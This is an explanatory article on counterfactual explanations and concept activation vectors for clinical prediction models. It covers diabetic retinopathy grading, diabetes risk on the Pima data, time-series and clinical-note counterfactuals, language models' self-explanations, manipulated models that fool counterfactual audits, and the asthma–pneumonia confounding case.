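# Counterfactual explanations and concept activation vectors for explaining deep-learning clinical predictions

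## What the two methods ask of a clinical prediction model

Counterfactual explanations and concept activation vectors are two methods for explaining the predictions of deep neural networks, which are programs that learn from labelled examples. In medicine, these networks estimate disease or risk from scans, photographs and patient records. Some match specialists in accuracy, but they output only a number or a grade, without the reasons for it. A counterfactual explanation is a version of one patient's data, changed as little as possible, for which the model gives a different, chosen output. A concept activation vector (CAV) represents a finding that clinicians recognise, such as a haemorrhage on the retina, as a direction inside the network. An analyst can use it to test whether that finding pushes the network towards a diagnosis. Both methods are "post hoc", meaning that they explain a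 model that is already trained.

### Two clinical models

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to loss of sight. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes a network built at Google that grades the disease as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative from a photograph of the back of the eye. The network takes a photograph of 779 by 779 pixels and returns a confidence between 0 and 1 for each grade. It was trained on more than 1.6 million photographs of 238,610 people. Each training photograph had a known grade, and the training process repeatedly made small adjustments to the network's internal numbers to bring its confidences closer to the known grades. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced CAVs in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* and used retinopathy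 grading as their medical test case.

Other models use measurements from the patient's record, such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI), to estimate the risk of diabetes. Even a few measurements can predict it well. In *Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction in the Framingham Offspring Study*, fasting glucose alone reached a C statistic of 0.876, and a fuller model that included BMI, parental diabetes and several blood markers reached 0.924. The C statistic is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a person who develops the disease than to one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, which proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict diabetes risk from records of women of Pima heritage, a Native American population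 at high risk. The public version of the dataset covers 768 women, 268 of them with diabetes, and has eight variables, including glucose, insulin, BMI, age and number of pregnancies. Smith, Everhart and colleagues (1988) had already tried an early neural network on the Pima population in *Using the ADAP Learning Algorithm to Forecast the Onset of Diabetes Mellitus*.

### From measurements to a decision

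The simplest possible risk model multiplies each measurement by a fixed number and adds up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

score = 0.04 × glucose + 0.1 × BMI − 9.

A patient with a glucose of 130 mg/dL and a BMI of 32 then has a raw score, or logit, of −0.6. A logit can take any value, so a standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)), converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. For this patient the probability is about 0.35. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. A model with several possible answers, like the retinopathy network, computes one logit for each.

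The gradient is the direction and rate at which an output changes when its inputs change slightly. In the invented model, one more unit of glucose raises the logit by 0.04 and one more unit of BMI raises it by 0.1. (BMI does not thereby matter more than glucose, since the two come in different units and glucose varies over a much wider range.)

To turn a probability into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold. In *Performance of a deep learning system for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (2022), commercial software gave each eye a severity score, and a score of 50 or more counted as referable. Lowering a threshold catches more people who have the disease but also raises more false alarms. Krause and colleagues needed five grades rather than a yes or no, so they used a cascade of thresholds. If the confidence for proliferative retinopathy passes its threshold, the photograph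 gets that grade. Otherwise, the same check follows for severe, then moderate, then mild, and a photograph that passes none of them is graded as free of retinopathy.

The choice of thresholds matters when explaining a prediction. Krause and colleagues compared their network with the consensus of three retina specialists and found 56 photographs on which the two differed by at least two grades. The network's grade was too high in 53 of these and too low in 3. They attribute this to running the network at a very sensitive setting, as suits a screening programme. So part of the reason a patient's result was "moderate" may be a threshold that someone chose after training. A counterfactual explanation can take that threshold into account because its target can be the final decision, whereas a test with CAVs works on the logits and leaves the threshold out.

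### Why the weights explain nothing to a clinician

The multipliers, or weights, in the invented formula are a fair explanation of its predictions, because they show that glucose and BMI both raise the risk, and by how much. A deep network also has weights, but it repeats the multiplying and adding many times. A first layer of units, or "neurons", forms many different weighted sums of the inputs and passes each through a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative values with zero. A second layer does the same to the results of the first, and so on until the last layer produces the logits. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A layer of 20 neurons produces 20 numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space of 20 dimensions. Layers in image networks often produce many thousands of numbers.

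A weight in the middle of such a stack connects one unnamed unit to another, and its effect on the result depends on all the weights around it. Wachter and colleagues describe a small network of this sort, trained to predict law students' grades, with 941 weights and 40 neurons. They considered even that hard to convey, since human working memory holds around seven items. The retinopathy network has millions of weights. The weights also have no fixed values that a reader could learn to interpret. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, note that training a deep network can produce different solutions from the same data, whereas training a linear model produces only one.

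Stacking also makes the gradient vary from input to input, whereas in the invented formula it is the same for everybody. In a deep network, a higher BMI may raise the risk steeply for one patient and hardly at all for another, so an explanation that is correct for one may be wrong for the next. Researchers therefore distinguish local explanations, which concern a single prediction, from global ones, which describe the model's behaviour across a whole dataset or class, such as all the photographs with severe retinopathy. Rahman and colleagues observe that global explanations help during development to check whether a model has picked up biases from its training data, but are very hard to obtain. Local explanations are more common in medical imaging.

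### What a saliency map shows, and what it leaves out

The best-known local explanation of an image model is the saliency map, a picture that marks the pixels to which a prediction is most sensitive. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* traces it to work by Simonyan and colleagues. For every pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the logit of the chosen class would change if that pixel's value changed slightly. The map shows the pixels with the largest rates brightest. A photograph of 779 by 779 pixels yields more than 600,000 such rates. Related methods, most commonly Grad-CAM, take the gradient at a late layer of the network and produce a coarser patch of colour. All of these pictures are often called heatmaps.

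A heatmap is quick to make and good for catching gross errors, such as a model relying on a pen mark or a fold in the tissue. It is much less helpful when the bright area lies where it should. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, say that such maps give the "where" but typically not the "what", meaning whether the region's texture, shape or size was predictive. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives an example from bird photographs. Heatmaps for different species tend to highlight the head or upper body, so they look almost identical and don't show whether colour, texture or the shape of a body part determined the prediction.

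In retinopathy, the grade can depend on what a lesion is. A microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and a small haemorrhage can both appear as a red dot. Krause and colleagues report that, when there are no other findings, the choice between the two determines whether the disease is graded mild or moderate. Dust on the lens can also look like a microaneurysm. A heatmap that highlighted the dot would look the same in all three cases, so the ophthalmologist could interpret it as whichever finding she expected.

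According to the survey, saliency maps also do not distinguish a pixel that supports a class from one that counts against it. They can also mark the wrong place. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 heatmaps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 marked a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed accurately to the lesion's core. That result concerns Grad-CAM on one type of network, and other combinations may do better. But Kim and colleagues report an experiment in which people often misread the maps, and they raise two objections that would apply even if the maps located lesions accurately. Each map explains only one image, so a person who wants to know about a whole class has to inspect the images one by one. The user also cannot choose which concepts a map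 picks up, so an ophthalmologist who wants to know about haemorrhages may get a map that has no bearing on them.

### A changed patient and a tested concept

Wachter and colleagues wrote for people subject to automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law. These people seldom have the training to understand a network's internals, which its owner may have reasons to keep secret. A counterfactual explanation avoids both problems because it describes only how the output depends on the input. To find one, a computer holds the network fixed and changes the patient's data as little as possible until the score reaches a chosen target. For one woman in the Pima data, with a target of 0.5, the explanation was that her risk score would have been 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level had been 154.3.

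In the invented formula above, the patient would reach a probability of 0.5 with a glucose of 145 instead of 130, or with a BMI of 38 instead of 32. Which change is smaller, and therefore gives the closer counterfactual, depends on the distance function, the rule for measuring the size of a change to a patient's data. The person who produces the explanation chooses this function, and the network has no bearing on the choice.

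Kim and colleagues wrote for analysts who want to test a suspicion about a trained network. The analyst collects examples of a concept, such as photographs showing scars from laser treatment, along with examples that lack it. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction in a layer's activations that leads from the non-concept examples towards the concept examples. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) then measures, for each photograph of a given grade, whether a small step in that direction would raise the grade's logit. The TCAV score is the share of photographs for which it would. For example, an analyst might find that a step towards laser scars raises the logit for proliferative retinopathy in 90 per cent of photographs with that grade (the figure is invented). The concept need not be one of the network's training labels, so a clinician can propose one years later and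 test it without retraining the network.

Both methods address what a model responded to in an image, which a heatmap leaves open. TCAV can only test concepts for which somebody thought to collect examples. A counterfactual search needs no such list, but for images it has to generate a new picture that could belong to a real patient, which is technically hard.

### Explaining the model and explaining the disease

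Both kinds of result describe a model, and a result can be correct about the model but make no medical sense. Lang and colleagues altered photographs of the outer eye to see what changed the predictions of a network that predicts low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, and one of the features they found was eye makeup. The finding is not evidence that makeup causes anaemia, but it was valuable because it exposed a pattern in the data that had nothing to do with blood. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* describes a similar case in which a network for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognise the traces of an emergency-room X-ray device. Pneumonia was more common among patients X-rayed with that device, so the traces predicted the label.

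Laser scars are a subtler example. Doctors make them when treating advanced retinopathy, so they are good evidence that a patient has had severe disease, and a network that responds to them is not making a mistake. But the scars result from the treatment and are not part of how the disease develops.

Wachter and colleagues state that their definition of a counterfactual requires no knowledge of what causes what, and they compare it to explaining why someone holds a belief. If a woman trusts a stranger because he is a Capricorn, then "If he were not a Capricorn, she would not trust him" truly explains her trust, but it is not evidence that Capricorns are honest or dishonest.

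Medical plausibility is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation is right about the model. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, distinguish two easily confused checks: whether changing the highlighted feature changes the prediction, and whether the explanation fits what pathologists know about the disease. An explanation can pass either check and fail the other. The first check bears on faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what the model uses, and an explanation that lacks it is worthless however sensible it sounds. A faithful but medically absurd explanation probably points the developer to a fault in the model or its data.

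### Choosing between the methods

Innani and colleagues, who surveyed more than 100 studies of AI on tissue slides, advise choosing a method based on the question, the type of model and the setting where people will use the answer. They recommend counterfactuals for finding out what flips a prediction and TCAV for measuring the influence of a clinical concept. They class counterfactuals as model-agnostic, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs, and TCAV as dependent on the model's internals. This difference may determine which method a hospital can use with closed software it has bought. If the hospital can submit altered records and see the scores, it can search for counterfactuals, but it cannot compute a CAV without the vendor's help. The table summarizes the choice.

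| | Counterfactual explanation | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What is the smallest change to this patient's data that would change the prediction? | Does this clinical finding push the model towards this diagnosis? |
| Scope | One patient | A whole class of patients |
| Access needed | Outputs suffice in principle; gradients make the search efficient; some image methods also use activations | Activations of at least one layer, and the gradient of the class's logit with respect to them |
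| Extra data needed | For records, data from other patients to scale the distance function; for images, usually a large set on which to train an image generator | Examples of the concept (sometimes about 30 are enough), non-concept examples, and inputs from the class |
| Form of the result | A changed record, often put as a sentence, or a changed image | A score from 0 to 1 for each concept, class and layer |
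| Users it suits | Patients and clinicians, for records; developers and auditors, for images | Developers and auditors, with a clinician to choose the concepts and judge the result |

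## Computing a counterfactual from a patient's record

Searching for a counterfactual is much like training a network, except that the program adjusts one patient's data instead of the network's weights. Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, a standard training algorithm, for the search and report that any algorithm able to train the network seems to work equally well.

### The quantity to minimise

Write x for the patient's actual data, x′ for a changed version, f(x′) for the model's output on the changed version, and y′ for the target output. The program looks for the x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

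λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The left-hand term is a penalty for missing the target. It is zero when the output equals the target and grows with the square of the gap. The right-hand term is the distance function, a penalty for moving away from the real patient. The number λ sets how heavily a miss counts against a change. If λ is too small, the cheapest solution is to leave the patient as she is and accept the miss. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target. (Many later papers attach the multiplier to the distance instead, so that raising it has the opposite effect.)

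The algorithm moves downhill in small steps, and with a deep network it can get stuck in a dip that is not the lowest one. The remedy is to run the search many times from different random starting values and keep the best result. The other dips can serve as alternative explanations.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes in all the variables, after dividing each by that variable's median absolute deviation (MAD):

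d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

Suppose five patients have BMIs of 24, 28, 31, 33 and 45. The median is 31, the distances from it are 7, 3, 0, 2 and 14, and the median of those distances (the MAD) is 3. Lowering a BMI by 6 therefore counts as a change of 6/3 = 2. If the highest BMI were 60 instead of 45, the MAD would still be 3, but the standard deviation would be much larger. The formula fails when more than half of the patients share the same value for a variable, because the MAD is then 0, and the analyst has to pick another scale.

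The sum of absolute changes is called the L1 or Manhattan distance. Minimizing it tends to produce counterfactuals that leave most variables unchanged, so they can be explained to the patient in a short sentence.

### One patient, several explanations

An invented model with two variables makes all of this easy to check by hand. It has the same weights as the formula in the previous section but a different constant:

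logit = 0.04 × (glucose − 120) + 0.10 × (BMI − 30)

A patient with a glucose of 150 mg/dL and a BMI of 35 has a logit of 1.7, which corresponds to a risk of 0.85. The target risk is 0.5, which corresponds to a logit of 0, so the logit has to fall by 1.7.

If the MADs are 20 for glucose and 5 for BMI, lowering glucose by one MAD reduces the logit by 0.8, while lowering BMI by one MAD reduces it by only 0.5. Minimizing the weighted L1 distance therefore changes only glucose, from 150 to 107.5, or about 2.1 MADs. Changing only BMI would take 3.4 MADs.

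The result also depends on λ. With λ at 10, the best x′ is the unchanged patient. At 100, glucose falls to 110 and the risk to 0.525. At 1,000, glucose falls to 107.8 and the risk to 0.503. The risk approaches 0.5 from above without reaching it, so a clinic that refers everybody at 0.5 or more would still refer this counterfactual patient. Whoever produces the explanation should run x′ through the model to check that it is valid, and should aim slightly beyond the threshold.

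Other rules give other answers for the same patient and the same model:

| Rule for the search | Glucose | BMI |
|---|---|---|
| L1 distance weighted by MAD | 107.5 | 35 |
| Squared distance weighted by MAD | 119.4 | 30.2 |
| Squared distance, unweighted | 144.1 | 20.3 |
| L1 distance, unweighted | 150 | 18 |
| L1 weighted by MAD, glucose frozen | 150 | 18 |
| L1 weighted by MAD, glucose no lower than 110 | 110 | 34 |
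| L1 weighted by MAD, target risk of 0.3 | 86.3 | 35 |

The patient would conclude from one row that her glucose is the problem, and from another that she must become underweight. All seven rows are correct about the model, so a counterfactual reported without its distance function and constraints is nearly impossible to interpret.

### The Pima network and its missing insulin values

Wachter and colleagues trained a diabetes network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each on the Pima records. For the search, they used the L1 distance weighted by MAD and limited each variable to the range seen in the training data. Besides the woman whose score would have been 0.51 with an insulin level of 154.3, they report two others who would have had the same score, one with an insulin level of 169.5 and the other with a glucose of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5.

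The sentences are admirably short, but insulin is the worst variable in this dataset to base them on. *PimaIndiansDiabetes* (2024), the data's documentation in mlbench, a package of datasets for the programming language R, warns that the original file contains physically impossible values, such as a blood pressure of 0. The corrected version in mlbench recodes every zero in glucose, blood pressure, skin fold thickness, insulin and BMI as missing. A recorded insulin of 0 therefore means that the woman's value is missing. Templ writes in *diabetes*, the notes to a synthetic replacement for the data, that blood pressure, skin fold and insulin are often missing together, in a pattern related to age.

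Wachter and colleagues do not print the women's original values or mention any correction for the zeros. If a woman's recorded insulin was 0, then "if your insulin level was 154.3" compares a measurement with a missing value. The network may have learned how women with an insulin result differ from women without one, and that difference could reflect who got the test as much as anything in their blood. A reader can't tell whether a woman's recorded value was real or missing, because the sentence gives neither the starting value nor the direction of the change.

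The zeros also leak into the rest of the computation. They shift the medians and the MADs, and with them the price of changing each variable. They also weaken the cap on ranges. In SCI2S's *Pima Indians Diabetes data set*, a description of the uncorrected file, insulin runs from 0 to 846 and BMI from 0 to 67.1, so a search confined to the observed range could still return a woman with a BMI of 0. The repair is to recode the zeros before training and to freeze any variable for which a patient has no measurement. (Anybody who wants to repeat the experiment should also know that, as Templ reports, the team that collected the records has asked people to stop redistributing them.)

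A different model of the same population produces quite different counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (Salazar, Denton and Salleb-Aouissi, 2022) uses a linear classifier and a weighted squared distance. For a woman with a glucose of 171 and a BMI of 33, the counterfactual had a glucose of 135 and a BMI of 25, while insulin rose only from 135 to 140. The paper's two other published cases follow the same pattern. Both the model and the distance differ from Wachter's, so the comparison cannot show which of them accounts for the shift from changing insulin to changing glucose. Neither set of counterfactuals should be read as a fact about diabetes in Pima women.

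### Choices that decide the answer

The analyst first chooses a target probability, which should be the threshold at which the clinic acts. A counterfactual that brings a patient down to 0.5 is no use to her if the clinic refers everyone above 0.3. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that using the label itself as the target, such as 0 for "no diabetes", encourages needlessly large changes, because the search continues after the decision has flipped. Their method, DiCE, uses a "hinge" penalty, which shrinks as the logit moves toward the target class and reaches zero at a fixed margin. For a low-risk target, that happens at a logit of −1, a probability of about 0.27. The margin makes the counterfactual more robust but requires a larger change.

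The counterfactual also depends on the distance function. Wachter and colleagues show this with a network that predicts law students' grades from college grade-point average (GPA), LSAT entrance exam score and race. One student had a GPA of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3, and the target was an average predicted grade. With an unweighted squared distance, the counterfactual had a GPA of 8.4, because GPAs span a much smaller range than exam scores and a change of several points added little to the distance. Dividing by each variable's spread brought the GPA down to 2.9, with an LSAT score of 34.1. The L1 distance with median absolute deviations (MADs) left the GPA unchanged and raised the LSAT score to 34.9.

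A MAD measures how much a variable differs between people, not how hard it is for one person to change. Age varies widely across patients, but no patient can lower their age. Difficulty is even harder to capture for categorical variables. DiCE counts any change of category as 1, and Mothilal and colleagues concede that frequencies in the data would not capture how hard it is to obtain, say, a new educational degree. They let users set the weights by hand.

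Freezing a variable amounts to giving it an infinite weight, as Salazar and colleagues do for family history. This makes sense if the patient is to act on the explanation, but less sense if someone is checking the model, because a search that cannot change age will never reveal that age determined the prediction. In *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) relay this objection from earlier work, which warns that emphasizing variables that are easy to change can hide a decision's dependence on those nobody can change. They also distinguish variables that change only as a result of others, for which the analyst needs to know which variables affect which.

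A search can keep every variable within its permitted range and still produce a patient unlike any real one, because the ranges don't constrain the combination. Williams and colleagues trace this to the objective that the search minimises. They show that, with squared penalties and a linear model, minimising it is equivalent to assuming that counterfactuals scatter evenly around the patient, whatever the rest of the population looks like. Their alternative treats the patient and her counterfactual as two related draws from the same population. A setting α between 0 and 1 fixes how closely they resemble each other. Near 1 the counterfactual stays close to the patient, and near 0 it may be anyone in the population. This method penalises a change less if it follows the usual correlation between two measurements than if it goes against it. Salazar and colleagues get a similar effect from the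 Mahalanobis distance, an older formula that takes correlations into account.

A counterfactual that changes fewer variables can change one of them more. On the Pima data, Salazar and colleagues measured how far the most-changed variable moved through the ranks of the population. It moved an average of 47 percentile points with their standard method and 65 with the version that changes few variables. DiCE averaged 78, though its competitors designed the comparison.

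The last choice is how many answers to give. DiCE searches for a set of k counterfactuals at once. Its objective adds up the hinge penalties and the distances from the patient, and then subtracts a reward for diversity. To compute the reward, it fills a k-by-k table with the values 1 / (1 + distance between counterfactual i and counterfactual j) and takes the determinant. For two counterfactuals the determinant is

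1 − 1 / (1 + distance)²

which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. In the invented example, "glucose 107.5" and "BMI 18" are on average 2.8 MADs apart per variable, the measure DiCE uses, so the reward is 0.93. A clinician who saw both would learn that the model responds to either measurement, which neither shows alone. Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on bail, income and credit data and found its sets much more diverse than those of earlier methods. They had no medical dataset.

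### Measurements over time

A patient's record usually has more than a single row of values. It may include daily potassium readings or an electrocardiogram (ECG) with hundreds of values, so it's not obvious what counts as a small change. Over a week of daily potassium readings, the L1 distance is the same for a drop of 1.4 on one day and a drop of 0.2 on all seven, since both add up to 1.4. These changes are very different clinically, because the first is a sudden dip and the second is a slightly lower baseline.

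Methods for time series therefore define "small" in other ways. Native Guide starts from the most similar recording from another class and adapts it towards the patient's own, so that only the key stretches differ. CoMTE swaps whole channels, where a channel is one variable over the full period, and tries to swap as few as possible. TSEvo uses a genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates candidates, and can alter single values as well as segments. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) describes *time series tweaking*, which changes short characteristic patterns until they match those of the other class. Unlike points moved separately, pieces borrowed from real recordings are known to have occurred in somebody, although the joins between them may still be implausible.

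*Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues, 2025) compares these three methods with a fourth, AB-CF, which replaces the most informative segments. The comparison used 100 test recordings from each of four datasets, three of ECGs and one on epilepsy. On one ECG dataset, 40 of AB-CF's counterfactuals were invalid, meaning that the model still predicted the original class. Native Guide produced 28 invalid counterfactuals, and CoMTE and TSEvo produced 10 each. On another ECG dataset, no method produced any. Validity therefore depends on the data as well as the method, and a published average can't establish it for a new dataset.

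The team then added random noise to the valid counterfactuals and found them highly sensitive to it. The noise went up to 1.2 times the recording's standard deviation, a level at which almost any explanation would suffer. Sensitivity to small amounts of noise is still a legitimate worry, since no electrode or patient reproduces a signal exactly. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* adds that the benchmark recordings used to test Native Guide are simpler than those from real clinics.

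Chukwu and colleagues describe a more basic problem, which they call a temporal blind spot. If a patient with diabetes eats less carbohydrate at noon, her glucose changes both then and afterwards. A method that edits only the noon value describes a day that could not have happened. They propose changing the sequence at one point and modeling the effect on everything later before computing a new prediction. This requires a model of the patient as well as of the classifier, and most of the 21 methods they list do not model the patient.

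In *UniCoMTE*, Li, Sencan and colleagues (2025) extended CoMTE to many kinds of network and tested whether an explanation found for one ECG also applied to similar ones. They report that their explanations were clearer and more widely applicable than those of LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score how much each input contributed to a prediction.

### Clinical notes and language models

The number of changed words is a poor measure of distance between two clinical notes. Replacing "denies chest pain" with "reports chest pain" alters one word and perhaps the diagnosis, while rewording the whole note may alter no medical fact. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) measures a change in findings instead. It prompts a language model to pick one group of related facts that together support the current diagnosis, and to negate, remove, weaken or replace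 them. The model must first copy the entire case word for word and then alter only the chosen passages. The edited case then goes back for a new diagnosis. Grouping the facts matters because findings in a note overlap, so deleting "fever" while leaving "temperature 39.2" would produce a case that contradicts itself.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in clinical evaluation, argues that medical edits also need a plausible direction, and that a diagnosis that changes only after an excessive or implausible edit may not have a useful explanation. It distinguishes citing facts that support the model's present answer from naming a realistic change that would make another answer more appropriate. A model may do either without the other, and the study recommends scoring them separately.

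One shortcut is to ask the language model itself what changes to the patient's record would have changed its prediction. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. In one task, seven language models predicted coronary heart disease from age, sex, systolic blood pressure and cholesterol. The researchers collected each model's predictions for all 1,936 combinations of values, so they could compute the true closest counterfactual for every case. They then asked the models for counterfactuals and submitted each answer in a fresh conversation, so that the earlier prediction could not influence the new one.

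When researchers simply asked OpenAI's o3 for a change that would flip the prediction, its answers always worked, but only because the changes were larger than necessary. Its heart disease answers went past the closest counterfactual by half the span of the dataset on average, and 34 per cent of them used the most extreme patient available. This is like telling a borderline patient that she'd be low-risk if she were young and had perfect blood pressure. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, o3's changes were often too small, and only around 40 per cent of them flipped the prediction. Across the seven models, 10 to 19 per cent of the heart disease answers matched the true closest counterfactual.

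Unstable predictions do not explain most of the language model's invalid answers, at least for the one model and income task that Mayne and colleagues tested. They reworded the question 50 times, and 91 per cent of the invalid answers stayed invalid under every wording. The results were also still poor with other distance functions, including Wachter's L1 with MADs.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. But the study found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance on this test, and extra reasoning did not seem to help, so a newer model needs its own test before a clinician relies on it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) adds a measure for such tests, the share of a model's edits that change words people had marked as evidence. It tested ten openly available models on everyday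 text, not clinical notes. For now, a counterfactual that a language model gives for its own prediction is best treated as a suggestion. Somebody has to resubmit the edited case to see whether the prediction changes, and try smaller edits to see whether they would have been enough.

### Ties, instability and what one answer hides

In the invented example, the search chose glucose because changing it by one MAD lowered the logit more than changing BMI by one MAD. If the MAD of glucose were 12.5 instead of 20, changing either variable alone would give a distance of exactly 3.4, and so would every mixture of the two changes. Infinitely many counterfactuals would then be equally close, and the program would print whichever it happened to reach. If the MAD were slightly higher or lower in next year's data, the explanation would switch entirely from one variable to the other, although neither the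 patient nor the model had changed. When different random starts give different answers at nearly the same distance, the alternatives should be reported too.

Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, study how much a counterfactual changes when the patient's data change slightly. They add a little random noise to the input, compute a new counterfactual and measure its average distance from the old one. For a linear model with two possible outputs, they prove that noise of variance 1 in each of d variables gives an expected squared distance of d − 1. The closest counterfactual is the point on the model's boundary directly opposite the patient, so noise towards or away from the boundary doesn't move it, while noise in any of the other d − 1 directions moves it by the same amount as the patient's data. With 100 variables, the expected squared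 distance is therefore 99.

For an arbitrary model, Artelt and colleagues prove only that if two patients differ by at most ε, their counterfactuals differ by at most 2ε plus twice the distance from the first patient to her counterfactual. This guarantee is loose, and it gets looser the further a patient is from the threshold. Two women with nearly identical records could therefore receive one demanding explanation and one easy one, which Artelt and colleagues regard as a form of unfairness. They propose requiring the counterfactual to lie where real patients with the target prediction are common, even if a closer one exists, and they found evidence that such plausible counterfactuals are more stable. *DiCE-Extended* (2025) instead adds a robustness term to DiCE's objective. It reports more stable counterfactuals, though some models needed more time to produce them. A quick check that needs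 neither method is to alter each measurement by about its laboratory error, repeat the search and see whether the same variables come up.

A single counterfactual also shows little of the model's behaviour, and Wachter and colleagues warn against using one to conclude that a model ignores race. Their law school data code race as 0 for white and 1 for Black. The search at first returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −1.0, so they ran it once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer counterfactual. For the two Black students they print, the counterfactual then changed both the exam score and the student's race. For the three white students, it changed only the score, so a reader who saw just those three explanations might have wrongly concluded that the network ignored race. A counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the prediction depends on it, but one that leaves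 race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to reach the target. The same holds for a clinical risk model and any variable that ought not to matter. Changing race alone and computing the new score is the direct test of whether race affects a patient's score. For bias across a population, Wachter and colleagues consider large-scale statistics a better tool than individual explanations.

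### Models built to mislead

Instability can also be deliberate. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, imagined a company that wants to favour one group while passing an audit. The auditor computes counterfactuals for both groups and compares their average distance from the original data, because a fair model should require changes of about the same size for women and men. The company trains its network so that a search starting from anyone's real data ends at a distant counterfactual. It also trains in a closer counterfactual, which the search finds only if someone first adds a small, secret change to the data. In one illustration, the change was half a year of age. The company can make this change for members of the favoured group to give them far easier counterfactuals.

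They built such networks to predict violent crime in communities and credit risk in individuals, and attacked four search methods, including Wachter's and DiCE. In the most extreme case, using Wachter's method on the crime data, the average distance was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the other, which looks fair. With the secret change, the other group's distance fell to 1.8, a twentyfold reduction. In the other seven combinations of method and dataset, it fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 4.5. The manipulated networks lost at most about three percentage points of accuracy, and one or two gained slightly. Checking whether the counterfactuals resembled real data would not have helped the auditor, since they looked about as realistic as those from an unmanipulated network.

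Slack and colleagues tried three defences on the crime data. Adding random noise to the starting point of the search cut the advantage to 1.2 times, but the network trained this way was only 75 per cent accurate, against 81 per cent for an unmodified one. Starting from entirely random values, as Wachter's original procedure does, left an advantage of 4.3 times. Letting the search change fewer of the 99 variables also weakened the manipulation, with little effect on accuracy. A network with a quarter of the parameters was harder to manipulate, but its accuracy fell from 80 to 72 per cent.

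Neither dataset is medical, and the motive for an attack in medicine would have to be different. For example, a vendor might want a risk score to look even-handed to a regulator. The attack also assumes that the company knows which search method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues leave open whether a network trained to deceive one method would also deceive another. Until someone settles that, an auditor has good reason to run more than one method and to keep the choice private.

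## Why a counterfactual explanation is not treatment advice

Suppose a doctor tells the invented patient with a glucose of 150 mg/dL and a BMI of 35, "If your glucose were 107.5, your risk would be 0.5." She could take this to mean that the model would output 0.5 if someone entered 107.5 instead of 150. She could also take it to mean that her chance of developing diabetes would fall to one half if her glucose really fell to 107.5, or that some drug or diet would bring her glucose down to 107.5 and her risk with it. A counterfactual search establishes only the claim about the model. The claim about her body depends on what causes the disease, and the claim about treatment also depends on everything else the treatment does.

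### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one of the methods produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general.

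For a patient without asthma, a model that has learned this pattern gives a valid counterfactual: "If you had a history of asthma, your predicted risk of death would be lower." This correctly describes the model's prediction but not the patient's actual risk, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous for anyone who does not get the extra care.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with a C statistic of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The team still judged them too risky to use. Caruana and colleagues infer that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, though they do not demonstrate it. The team worried more that the networks might contain other such patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later analyzed the records of 14,199 of these patients with a model whose every term can be plotted, and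 they found the asthma effect again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspect the same cause.

*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* attributes the error to the question people asked the model. The data could show how likely a patient was to survive with usual hospital care, but the project's goal was to predict who would survive at home. The original researchers openly assumed that the two answers would be similar for low-risk patients, but this assumption failed for patients with asthma.

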